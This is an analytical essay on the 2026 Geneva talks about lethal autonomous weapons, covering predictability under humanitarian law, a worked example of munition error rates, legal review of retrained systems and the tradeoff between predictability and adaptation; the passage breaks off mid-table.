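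Whether a state is a party to the protocol doesn't reliably show what it thinks the law implies. Neither Israel nor Pakistan is a party, but in Geneva Israel relied on the exact wording of Article 51 to resist a predictability requirement, while Pakistan made one of the fullest arguments in favour.

### The dispute over "anticipated"

The GGE was debating a draft ban on using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". On 2 September, Israel asked the group to delete "anticipated". Israel argued that Article 51 does not require a weapon's effects to be anticipated, and that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected civilian harm from information reasonably available before the attack. According to the UN transcript, Israel concluded that being able to foresee a weapon's effects is not a separate legal condition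 for using it. Unexpected things often happen on a battlefield, and Israel thought a rule that ignored this would be impossible to implement.

Austria replied that the draft ban fully reflected existing law. Pakistan explained this view by saying that a person has to decide, based on a system's anticipated effects, whether using it will comply with IHL, and can do so only if the system's behaviour can be anticipated. Brazil likewise based the requirements of predictability and reliability on the need to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

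Speaking jointly, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security conceded more to Israel, accepting that IHL treaties do not include predictability as a separate legal requirement. They called it an "implicit operational necessity", because the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality depend on attackers being able to foresee the effects of their attacks. According to the UN transcript, they thought the words "cannot be anticipated" already expressed the idea of predictability, so the text did not need the word itself.

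Singapore had warned the day before against setting the standard too high. It said that the standard under IHL is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", and that the ICRC's commentaries assess a weapon by its normal, intended or expected use. It had also pointed out that a state can never determine the exact circumstances in which a weapon will engage its target, since the weather or the enemy's plans may change.

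The United States opposed a new prohibition and denied that IHL contains any abstract requirement to understand a weapon. But it also said that the rules on attacks always require an assessment of anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths. How thorough the assessment must be depends on what is feasible, for example how much time there is.

Israel is right that Article 51's clause on weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit does not mention anticipating those effects. The article's proportionality rule does use the word "anticipated", but to describe the military advantage. Still, Israel accepts a duty to estimate civilian harm, and that duty would mean little if an attacker could freely use a weapon whose harm was impossible to estimate. Israel also offered to accept wording under which a weapon's targeting functions operate in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable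 manner", and objected mainly to requiring predictable effects. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns an attacker who makes every reasonable effort but still cannot tell what the weapon would do to civilians. On the Utrecht view, this attacker cannot make the assessments the law requires and so should not launch. On Israel's view, the lack of foresight would not by itself make the attack unlawful.

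The GGE's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (UN, 2026). The final text left out the word "predictable", but it is not binding and does not change the treaty rules.

### What the ICRC wants states to prohibit

The ICRC (2022) called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its main legal reason is the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) presents the draft wording on anticipation and predictability as a way to implement that ban. The ICRC told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. To control those effects, they must be able to anticipate, direct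 and limit them.

The ICRC also gives a practical reason in an advocacy paper (2026). It says that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, and that AI increases unpredictability "exponentially". The claim about AI is too sweeping, because a trained model that can tell a radar from a greenhouse may make a strike easier to foresee than a simple sensor that homes in on any large piece of metal. The concern about time and place is stronger, because it applies even to a weapon that never misidentifies anything.

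Suppose an army uses a civilian bus to carry troops on Monday and returns it to its owner on Tuesday. A munition trained to find that bus may identify it correctly on Wednesday and kill the passengers. The ICRC uses a similar case to argue that states should restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, since these rarely become civilian between launch and impact. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), most present use is against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision. Much of the predictability of today's systems therefore comes from where forces use them.

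The ICRC's case is weaker for "explained" than for "predicted". Commanders need an estimate of harm to apply the proportionality rule, but they do not need to know why the software selected one truck over another. The UK told the GGE that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Norway wanted to keep the terms but granted that the measures containing them might not be direct obligations under IHL. The ICRC called them "bridging concepts" that help users comply with the law, and argued that states should also add rules specific to autonomous weapons, as they did for mines in an earlier CCW protocol.

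### A munition that is right 97% of the time

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. One hypothetical munition attacks military trucks without further human approval. In 10,000 simulated engagements it picks a real military truck 9,700 times, so its manufacturer advertises it as 97% accurate. Its errors are concentrated in towns, because the minibuses and delivery vans it mistakes for military trucks are common there and rare elsewhere.

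| Setting | Engagements | Wrong targets | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Towns and villages | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| All settings | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

A commander wants to send ten of these munitions against a supply column that is passing through a town. If each wrong strike there would kill three civilians on average, the expected number of deaths from such errors is:

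munitions × error rate in that setting × deaths per error

The advertised error rate of 3% gives 10 × 0.03 × 3 = 0.9 expected deaths, and the 21% rate for towns gives 10 × 0.21 × 3 = 6.3. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 26% at the 3% rate and 91% at the 21% rate. IHL sets no number at which civilian harm becomes excessive, but an attack that looks acceptable with one expected death may not be acceptable with six.

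The munition is not indiscriminate by nature, since an army can keep it in open country, where it is wrong once in a hundred engagements. Using it in the town raises a separate legal question. Lawyers would probably start with the duty to verify targets, because the proportionality rule was written mainly to protect bystanders, and a minibus that the munition misidentifies as a truck is the target of the attack. Under either rule, the lawfulness of an attack in the town depends on the 21% error rate there, and the average error rate is close to irrelevant.

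Under Israel's standard, a commander who has seen the table must use the rate for towns, because that information is plainly available. If the testers have the table but told the commander only "97%", the commander may have acted reasonably while the state failed in its review. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, supports this division of responsibility in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He writes that commanders are entitled to assume that the systems their state issues comply with the law, within any limits set out in the review or the instructions for use. A review that omits the difference between town and country would therefore mislead everyone who relies on it.

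The hardest case arises when nobody recorded where the errors occurred. Israel's reading might then allow the commander to work from 3%, as the best figure available. That seems wrong if the state could have spent an afternoon sorting its own test results by setting. The duty to do everything feasible, together with Article 36, counts against a state that relies on ignorance it could easily have fixed. Israel's argument is much stronger when the enemy causes the surprise. If the other side starts painting its trucks to look like school buses on the morning of the attack, no earlier test would have revealed the new error rate, and the commander's estimate may have been reasonable even though it was badly wrong.

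Singapore's point also holds under the test. The commander needs a defensible estimate of the civilian harm from this weapon in this town, but does not need to know which of the ten munitions will go astray. Artillery is lawful even though gunners have never known exactly where a particular shell will land, only how widely shells scatter at a given range.

IHL therefore requires some predictability, but only in the effects of an attack, not in each of the weapon's actions. Having some basis for estimating civilian harm is a strict requirement, because without one nobody can apply the proportionality rule. How good the estimate must be depends partly on what is feasible. Attackers can then weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. A very useful weapon may lawfully cause more expected civilian harm than a marginal one, but attackers still need an estimate of that harm.

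An accuracy score also cannot replace the judgement that follows. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will weaken if states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. The 6.3 in this example is an input to such an assessment, and someone still has to decide whether stopping the supply column is worth it.

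### Right answers for reasons nobody knows

The table gives error rates without explaining them. Boothby asks whether good test results are enough to justify using a system if no one knows how it turns inputs into outputs. The system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. The munition might recognise military trucks by the dust they raise on unpaved roads. It would then pass every test in dry weather but fail when rain kept the dust down.

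He asks whether, under Article 51, an attack process can count as discriminating if nobody can predict its outcome or determine with acceptable reliability whether it complies with the proportionality rule, but he leaves the question open. An unexplained system may still be predictable enough if testers have tried it in rain, snow and town traffic and its error rates hold steady. An explanation is most valuable for conditions the tests haven't covered, because engineers who knew about the dust would know to worry about the rain.

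Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with national policy setting thresholds according to what the AI is for and what would happen if it failed. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require complete confidence, while most uses of force might require a high or very high level. These thresholds would give reviewers a standard to apply, although a single score for trustworthiness could hide a cluster of errors, just as the 97% figure does.

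People make mistakes too, and Boothby thinks any comparison should account for that. To him, the main difference is that investigators can usually identify, understand and learn from a human error, but may not be able to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong inside an AI system. The Lieber Institute article also warns anyone who would make explanation a legal condition that systems already in service search for and identify targets, and that a state fighting for its survival will probably use whatever gives it an advantage, even if some interpretations of the law would prohibit it.

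### When does a changed system need a new review?

An ordinary bomb changes little after its legal review, so the review can stay valid for decades. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, but the protocol does not specify how much an existing weapon must change to count as new. One contributor to *JUSTICE* argues that AI enhancements to existing munitions, such as the Spike LR II missile, fall under Article 36. Governments are divided over whether the rule already covers such changes. At the GGE, Russia considered a separate provision on modifications unnecessary, while Switzerland thought one was needed because the duty to review new weapons does not explicitly include modifications.

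A model may need new legal advice even if none of its parameters has changed. Reviewers assess a weapon for its intended circumstances of use, and Boothby writes that a change in those circumstances calls for further advice. If the army bought the munition for desert roads and now wants to use it in towns, the original review may not have covered that use.

Retraining between missions raises the question of how much a weapon must change before it needs a new legal review. Suppose engineers update the munition and repeat the simulation. Errors fall from 90 to 10 in 9,000 engagements in open country, but rise from 210 to 270 in 1,000 engagements in towns. The overall error rate falls from 3% to 2.8%, so anyone who looked only at the average would see a modest improvement and no reason to seek legal review.

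The draft before the GGE would have required a review of changes with a "substantial impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The UK preferred "material impact", which it said was more familiar in legal reviews. The updated munition would probably meet either test, since it now misidentifies vehicles in towns more often. New Zealand objected that a force may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial, and suggested covering any change that "may affect" these functions. Under that wording, almost every retraining would trigger a review. The United Arab Emirates supported the higher threshold so that minor changes would not automatically need review.

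The American proposal was based on legal consequences instead. A modification would need review if it could make every use of the weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which forces may lawfully use it. Whether the munition's update needs review therefore depends on the first approval. If that approval limited the munition to open country, the update does not change where the army may use it, and no new review is needed. If the approval allowed some attacks in towns, the higher error rate there could make some of them unlawful, so lawyers must review the munition again.

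The American test is the most useful of these because it focuses on the conditions where a change could make a lawful attack unlawful. New Zealand's objection still applies, though, since somebody has to discover that the error rate in towns has risen. Engineers could do this without a full legal review by running the same tests on every version, reporting the results separately for each setting, and sending the case to a lawyer whenever a rate passes a limit set in the first review. They would need to use statistics to work out how many test cases to run.

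If a weapon learns while in use, there is no pause in which to run those tests. Israel told the GGE that lawful updates may take place without human involvement at the time, within legal and technical constraints that people have set in advance. The original review then has to cover every version of the system that could emerge during a mission. A reviewer might manage this for a munition that learns only which routes avoid enemy radar, while the part that identifies trucks stays fixed. If the munition can also change how it identifies trucks, the 21%, and with it the commander's estimate of civilian deaths, may be out of date before the munition reaches the town.

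## Why did the 2026 Geneva text on autonomous weapons drop the word "predictable"?

The GGE dropped the word "predictable" from its draft text on autonomous weapons between the afternoon of 3 September 2026 and the following evening, when it adopted its final report. States settled the last changes in closed meetings, and nobody gave a reason for dropping the word in the public sessions. The earlier debate does show who objected to it, what they wanted instead and how close the two sides came to a compromise.

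The GGE works by consensus, so a single state can block the whole text. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*), kept a "rolling text" and revised it between rounds of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions going back to November 2024. "Predictable" had probably been added and removed before, because France and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots both welcomed its return in September 2026.

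### The December 2025 text

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, did not use the word "predictable" but contained much of the idea. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also recommended that the people responsible for using a weapon be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. This recommendation specified who must foresee what, which simply requiring "predictable" weapons does not.

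Under another clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters are the limits of the task, not the parameters inside a trained model.

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to attack radars inside a ten-kilometre square for forty minutes. If the munition learns a better route around a jammer, its target type, area and time limit all stay the same. If it extends its time limit by half an hour because it has found nothing, it has changed its mission, and the clause would call for a person to intervene. The clause is less clear about a munition that adjusts its recogniser in flight and starts treating trucks with large antennas as radars. Its orders still specify radars, but it now attacks trucks as well. The December text did not define "mission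 parameters", so a state could argue that they had not changed.

The clause covered only significant changes, allowed them if a person intervened, and used the word "should", so it fell well short of a ban on learning during use.

### How "predictable" returned

Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, describes the next version of the text, dated 5 June 2026. One clause in that version said states should be able to sufficiently predict, rely on, trace and explain how autonomous weapons operate. The version also kept the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Its clause on changes during a mission now covered target parameters as well as mission parameters, which would have made it harder to excuse a munition that starts attacking trucks mid-mission.

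The chair circulated a draft final report in July and suggested changes to it in early August. According to the UN transcript of 2 September, he removed "adequate" from the paragraph on predictability because he considered it ambiguous. He also extended the paragraph to the weapons' effects, since the earlier version had covered only their operation. Delegates read out the new wording, under which states should ensure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable.

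Adding a reference to effects brought the paragraph closer to what IHL is concerned with, but removing "adequate" made it look stricter just as the group needed every state's agreement. Much of the debate on 2 September was about restoring the word.

### How predictable is predictable enough?

Turkey argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic technical standard for learning systems. It said the new wording, read literally, could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, even one with a human operator. It asked for a qualifier: "adequately", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible". France also wanted a qualifier, and reminded the group that these weapons would use machine learning and that total explainability might not be possible or necessary. Australia, Singapore, Japan and the UK made similar requests that afternoon, according to the UN transcript.

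Norway thought nobody reading the paragraph in good faith would take it to require certainty, so it saw no strict need for a qualifier, but it was willing to consider one. Pakistan, which had defended the paragraph most fully, said the next day that it was "not seeking absolute predictability" and agreed that nobody could achieve it. Pakistan was open to any qualifier, as long as the text still required a system to be predictable enough for people to anticipate its behaviour and effects.

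"Adequately" on its own leaves open what the predictability has to be adequate for. Australia gave the best answer, that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. The states that argued about how strict the requirement should be were close to agreement, and a qualifier would probably have satisfied most of them.

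### Disagreement over the terms

Russia objected instead that it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them but said it would have difficulty accepting a text that merely mentioned them. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" if a suitable adverb qualified them, but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which it said were not IHL terms and had no common interpretation. Israel also found those two terms unclear. The United Arab Emirates supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability, but did not want to treat predictability, explainability and traceability as absolute technical requirements while they lacked agreed definitions.

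The UK held that none of the disputed terms had a distinct legal meaning, but pointed out that they were widely used technical terms. It was particularly concerned about "traceable", which Pakistan and Brazil had linked to holding people accountable. The UK warned that the word does not generally mean tracing a weapon back to the person who decided to use it. It considered the technical sense, reconstructing a system's data and logic, so close to explainability that it suggested keeping only "explainable".

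Asking only for explanations would have had a drawback, because the text might not then have required anyone to keep logs. Pakistan and Brazil also had a point, since a record of what a weapon did can help investigators establish who was responsible, even though it does not name that person.

On 3 September, Nottingham University, an observer, proposed a definition for each term, according to the UN transcript. It defined predictability as "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. The limit to foreseeable conditions would have ruled out the absolute reading that worried Turkey. However, the definition did not specify who has to do the anticipating, and it left out the effects that the chair had just added. No state took up the definitions in the public session that afternoon.

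### Objections that a qualifier could not meet

China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", leaving only "reliable". It argued that international rules should respect states' sovereign jurisdiction and their different national and military circumstances, and avoid interfering in their domestic affairs. China was resisting outside standards for how it builds and manages its weapons, so a softer adverb would not have answered its objection.

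The United States said the paragraph raised "serious concerns". It proposed instead that states test the reliability of autonomous weapons so that people could understand them and use them in line with the IHL rules on attacks. Its version kept "reliability" and "anticipated effects" but dropped the other three terms. Israel could accept "sufficiently predictable" functions but wanted to delete the second half of the sentence, on effects.

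More than a dozen states spoke in favor of the paragraph, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Pakistan, Panama, Peru and Spain. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with many drones, said that anyone responsible for using such a weapon must have an interest in its being reliable and predictable, and called the paragraph "ordinary common sense". Ireland wanted the concepts in the text so that later negotiators could carry them forward. But the report needed consensus, so any one of the objectors could block it even if a majority supported the paragraph.

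### A way to keep the substance without the words

Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security accepted that the terms were uncertain. To get around the dispute, they proposed writing what the terms required into the rest of the text, so that less would depend on four terms in one paragraph.

They argued that other provisions already covered much of this. The ban on weapons with effects that "cannot be anticipated" covered predictability. Provisions on testing, stable performance and biased data covered reliability, and those on understanding a weapon's capabilities and limitations covered explainability. Traceability had the least coverage, so they proposed adding a sentence saying that states should keep records, "such as operational logs", that would allow them to review how a weapon had functioned. The text would then keep the substance of the disputed paragraph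 even if the group could not agree on the paragraph itself.

The proposal usefully replaced vague adjectives with things that people could check. An inspector can more easily establish whether a force kept its logs than whether its weapon was "traceable". But for predictability, the proposal depended on the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate, which was also contested. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) had singled out that ban among the prohibitions it wanted states to keep. Besides Israel's objection to the word "anticipated", the United States complained that the ban was unclear and duplicated the paragraph requiring all use to comply with IHL.

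Austria said it found these concerns hard to understand because the ban had long been in the text and no delegation had questioned it. The United States maintained that it had objected consistently.

### The draft of 3 September

The chair issued a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left. It removed "explainable" and restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". It also moved "predictable" to the second half of the sentence, next to "traceable" and without a qualifier. According to the UN transcript, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed under IHL, while many others attached great importance to them. He said he had added wording to clarify what the concepts required in this context.

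Turkey said its concern remained because the adverb now qualified the wrong word. Chile, Pakistan, Peru and others regretted the loss of "explainable". The United States preferred to delete the whole paragraph, and Israel supported deletion. The United States was still willing to work with the concepts but expected this to take "quite a bit more work".

The United States also asked for a clearer link between this group of paragraphs and compliance with IHL. Pakistan and Ireland were open to that, and Pakistan had already accepted a qualifier. A compromise was therefore in sight by late afternoon. Weapons would have had to be adequately predictable for the purpose of complying with IHL, which was close to what Australia had suggested the day before.

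The chair still had six requests to speak when he said he assumed that nobody had a "magic solution" and set the paragraph aside. Earlier that afternoon, he had also set aside the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate, after Russia proposed adding a long passage from the group's 2019 report and the United States said it would want significant edits. Both provisions were still unresolved when the public discussion of the draft ended.

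### What did the adopted report keep?

The UN's disarmament office lists no formal session for the morning of Friday 4 September (UNODA, 2026). In the last public session that day, the chair read out how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. After a statement by Turkey, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic way to keep working past a deadline. He asked the states to reconvene in another room at 7:30 that evening to finish and adopt the report, according to the United Nations transcript.

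The group adopted the report that night as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because the group had agreed on a set of elements by consensus. The report describes an autonomous weapon by what a combination of weapons and technological components can do. Sari notes that in a network of sensors and weapons, this combination may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which components make up the weapon. This also makes prediction harder, because a commander may not know which sensor will supply the target.

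Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the June text and found that all four terms had been removed. The final report also omitted the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, as well as several provisions on changes to a weapon.

| Provision | 18 December 2025 | 3 September 2026 | Adopted report, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included, but disputed | Gone |
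| "Predictable" | Absent | Included, without a qualifier | Gone |
| "Reliable" | Absent | Included, with "adequately" | Gone |
| "Traceable" | Absent | Included | Gone |
| "Explainable" | Absent | Removed that morning | Gone |
| Limit on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | Included; mentions real-time machine learning | Apparently included, for "material" changes | Gone |
| Review of modified weapons | Included | Included, but disputed | Gone |
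| Ban on making weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Included | Removed that morning | Gone |

The public record partly supports this account. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 38 on Thursday, but Turkey called it paragraph 37 on Friday, so the group had removed an earlier paragraph by then. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate came earlier in the text. Deleting it would explain the new number, but so would deleting any other earlier paragraph.

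The record is less consistent with the report that states dropped the clause on mission parameters. In its Friday statement, Turkey said it understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. So some version of the clause seems to have been in the text a few hours before adoption. Either the states removed it that evening, or they kept a weaker version that Hankyoreh 21 did not count as the same clause. On Turkey's reading, the munition that learns a new route around a jammer would have been acceptable even with the clause in place.

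If Hankyoreh 21 is right, the report lost its limit on self-modification and its review of later changes, the two provisions that dealt most directly with weapons that change after approval. The report kept legal reviews of new weapons but would not specifically mention a retrained or self-adjusting recogniser. The magazine quotes Moon Ah-young of the peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the formal sessions in Geneva, as warning that investigators would have less basis for working out what went wrong in an accident. Turkey stated for the record that the elements do not create new legal obligations or alter existing ones.

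### Which explanations does the record support?

The best-supported explanation is procedural. The group needed consensus, but the United States and Israel preferred to delete the paragraph, China had asked to remove the word, and Russia would not accept undefined terms. The chair had little time to produce a text that all of these states could agree to. By Thursday, supporters of the paragraph were accepting losses to save the report, which left them little leverage over states that might accept no text at all. Germany, for example, deeply regretted the removal of the ban on manufacture but said it would join consensus regardless.

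The difficulty of predicting learning systems does less to explain the deletion. Turkey raised this difficulty directly, but it asked for an adverb rather than deletion, and Pakistan was ready to accept one. The states that pushed hardest against the paragraph objected on grounds of IHL, unclear terms or sovereignty. They may also have wanted to protect adaptive weapons, but they did not make that argument in these sessions. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that governments see predictability and adaptation as incompatible.

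Vague terminology better explains why the text dropped "explainable" and "traceable" than why it dropped "predictable". India and Israel both complained about the first two words but were prepared to accept "predictable" in some form. Israel objected to the demand for predictable effects. Russia included predictability in its complaint, but it also offered to define the term, and a definition was available the next day.

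The deletion may also have been part of a trade. In the same closed meetings, states were negotiating whether the text should say "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Supporters of the first feared that the second would allow control without human involvement. One side could plausibly have given up "predictable" in return for a concession in the paragraphs containing this phrase, but no delegation described such a deal in the public sessions.

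### The November Review Conference

The GGE could only make recommendations. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, would decide what to do next. Before it opened, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of its main committees, proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries had wanted to move faster, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027.

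The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a weaker result, a pledge by states to hold further discussions to develop new rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. About 100 countries had supported legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the outcome "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse. Delegations that want the new rules to include "predictable" will have to propose it again, and at least three of the states that objected to the September paragraph also opposed binding rules in November.

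## Does demanding predictability forbid useful adaptation?

In Geneva, hardly any state argued that requiring predictability would prevent useful adaptation. Some engineers do see a conflict. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) describe a tension between the need for a weapon system to predictably do the right thing in ethically difficult conditions and the need for it to respond quickly when conditions are unpredictable. Whether a ministry can have both depends largely on what it asks people to predict.

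### Why a requirement might rule out the best tactics

A new tactic often works because the enemy has not prepared for it. If a ministry let a system use only tactics that the commander's staff could foresee, those would be roughly the tactics the enemy already expects. The staff would base their forecasts on manuals, exercises and past battles, and the enemy's staff can study much of the same material.

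The loss would be greatest with the most capable systems, which a ministry buys partly to find options that people miss. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which otherwise puts predictability ahead of performance, accepts that people use AI partly in the hope of original outputs they could not have predicted. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in an Effective Altruism Forum post that people may be unable to predict the actions of a system more intelligent than they are. If they are right, requiring people to predict each action would exclude every such system, even one that behaved well.

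Even a modest AI system will sometimes surprise its makers, because its training cannot cover every situation. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) adopts a definition of intelligence that reflects this limit, namely the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

An enemy can also learn how a fixed system behaves. If 500 drones carry the same frozen recogniser, an enemy who captures one can test camouflage on it until they find a pattern that works, and the same camouflage will probably fool the other 499. Feldman and colleagues call this uniformity a "predictable single point of failure". They worry especially about armed forces that adapt public models, because engineers often retrain only a small part of such a network. A flaw the enemy finds in the public version is therefore likely to remain in the military one.

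This is a good argument against using one unchanging model everywhere, but a weaker argument for letting models learn during use. Feldman and colleagues recommend building several different models for the same task and rebuilding them regularly. Engineers could test each model before a mission, although ten models would need ten sets of tests. Feldman and colleagues also note that in cybersecurity, a more adaptable classifier is easier to manipulate, and attackers can flood it with false alarms while making real threats harder to detect. Similarly, an enemy who knows that a recogniser learns from each day's images can influence what it learns by choosing what appears in them.

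Some fights also leave no time for invention. Feldman and colleagues compare combat between well-matched AI systems to unarmed fighting, in which people study each other first but rely on trained reflexes once they start to strike. By that comparison, the ability to devise a new tactic is of little use to a ship's defensive gun with two seconds to fire, but it might greatly help a drone that spends six hours looking for a way around enemy radar.

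### Foreseeing effects instead of actions

International humanitarian law requires attackers to estimate the effects of an attack. It does not require them to foresee each action, as the argument from novelty assumes. Suppose a navy orders a group of uncrewed boats to stop enemy craft from crossing a strait for one night. The boats may invent a formation that no officer has seen. Their commander needs to know which vessels they may attack, where and for how long, and how likely they are to hit a fishing boat. If these things stay the same whatever formation the boats choose, an unexpected formation does not cause a problem.

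Wood makes a similar argument about a drone that maps a network of tunnels, an example from UNIDIR. Its operators cannot foresee its exact actions, but he points out that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of simple software that always gives the same output for the same input. Wood thinks the useful question is what the system would do in various situations. If the operators know that the drone turns back at 40% battery and stops at closed doors, they can use it responsibly without knowing how many doors there are. His argument does not cover systems that learn during use, because such learning can cause much deeper unpredictability.

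*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the civilian example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes for a surprising result. Nobody needs to predict the wording, but the company wants to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade its audience.

But new actions can have new kinds of effects. The boats might learn to block the enemy by crowding ferries into its path. They would fire no shots, stay in their area and finish by dawn, so they would break none of the limits that their commander had written with gunfire in mind. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that evaluations cannot rule out such effects, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure".

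A ministry can partly answer this by listing what the boats may do instead of what they may not do. Nobody has tested or approved herding ferries, so it falls outside the operating envelope even though nobody thought to prohibit it. This helps only if the boats, or somebody watching them, can detect the herding.

Effects that depend on physics are the easiest to limit. A boat with fuel for 60 kilometres will not travel 200, whatever it has learned. Effects that depend on how others react, such as a frightened ferry captain's response to the boat, are much harder to limit. Feldman and colleagues think it may be impossible to predict with confidence how a fight between two equally matched, highly capable AI systems would unfold. A requirement to foresee effects instead of actions therefore leaves a lot of room for adaptation, but less where the main danger comes from how other people or machines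 react.

### The comparison with mission command

Armies already give people freedom to adapt through mission command, in which a commander sets the aim, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates choose the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Prussian army about 150 years ago and notes that NATO has made it its overarching command philosophy. The paper proposes a similar approach to highly autonomous machines. It argues that the more familiar demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them.

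The comparison supports the argument about effects. A colonel tells a captain to hold a bridge until noon and not to shell the village beside it. The captain may surprise the colonel with every move and still be predictable in the ways that matter. But mission command does not leave the method completely open. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, defines the commander's intent as an expression of an operation's "purpose, method and end state", so subordinates get at least an outline of how to proceed.

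Mission command also depends on trust, shared understanding and what soldiers call disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues compare such principles with what machines can do, and for several they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. A colonel who orders a captain to keep a road open can leave much unsaid. Both know the order does not mean shooting at refugees who block the road, because they share years of training and an ordinary human upbringing. With a machine, either the designers must have anticipated the refugees or the testers must have discovered the problem.

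Captains and machines also differ in responsibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation. A ministry can give a machine the authority to choose a route, but it cannot make the machine answer for the consequences. A captain who shells the village may face a court martial, which is one reason the colonel can count on the captain to obey the order. Because people keep all the responsibility for what a machine does, they arguably need stronger evidence that it will respect its limits than they would need for a captain.

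Copies of one model are also more likely than human officers to make the same mistake. If 500 captains receive a badly worded order, most will probably understand it and the rest will misread it in different ways, while 500 copies of a model may all make the same mistake at once. But engineers can test a model in 10,000 simulated bridge defences, which no army can do with a captain. They may therefore have better evidence of how the model will behave than an army has for a captain, as long as the real defence resembles the simulated ones.

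Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes "advance control directives" to govern a system's behaviour during a set period when it will be out of contact and nobody can intervene. The writers of these directives would have to anticipate the system's strengths and weaknesses. A directive is close to a commander's intent for a subordinate who cannot call back with a question. However, a captain ordered to hold a bridge will realise, even without a radio, that there is nothing left to hold if it collapses. A machine may go on defending the site unless its directive covers the collapse in advance.

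### A limit or a price

A simple model makes the choice between a requirement and a tradeoff clearer. In both cases, a ministry wants the most valuable system, but it treats the chance of unapproved effects differently:

Requirement: maximise mission value, subject to P(effects outside the approved envelope) ≤ ε

Tradeoff: maximise mission value − λ × P(effects outside the approved envelope)

Here ε (epsilon) is the highest probability the ministry will accept. The weight λ (lambda) is the number of successful missions it would give up to prevent one case of unapproved harm. Mission value is simply the success rate. Suppose the ministry can choose among three systems, with invented figures:

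| System | Success rate | Chance of unapproved harm | Per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed | 80% | 0.1% | 800 successes, 1 harm |
| B: adaptive | 92% | 1% | 920 successes, 10 harms |
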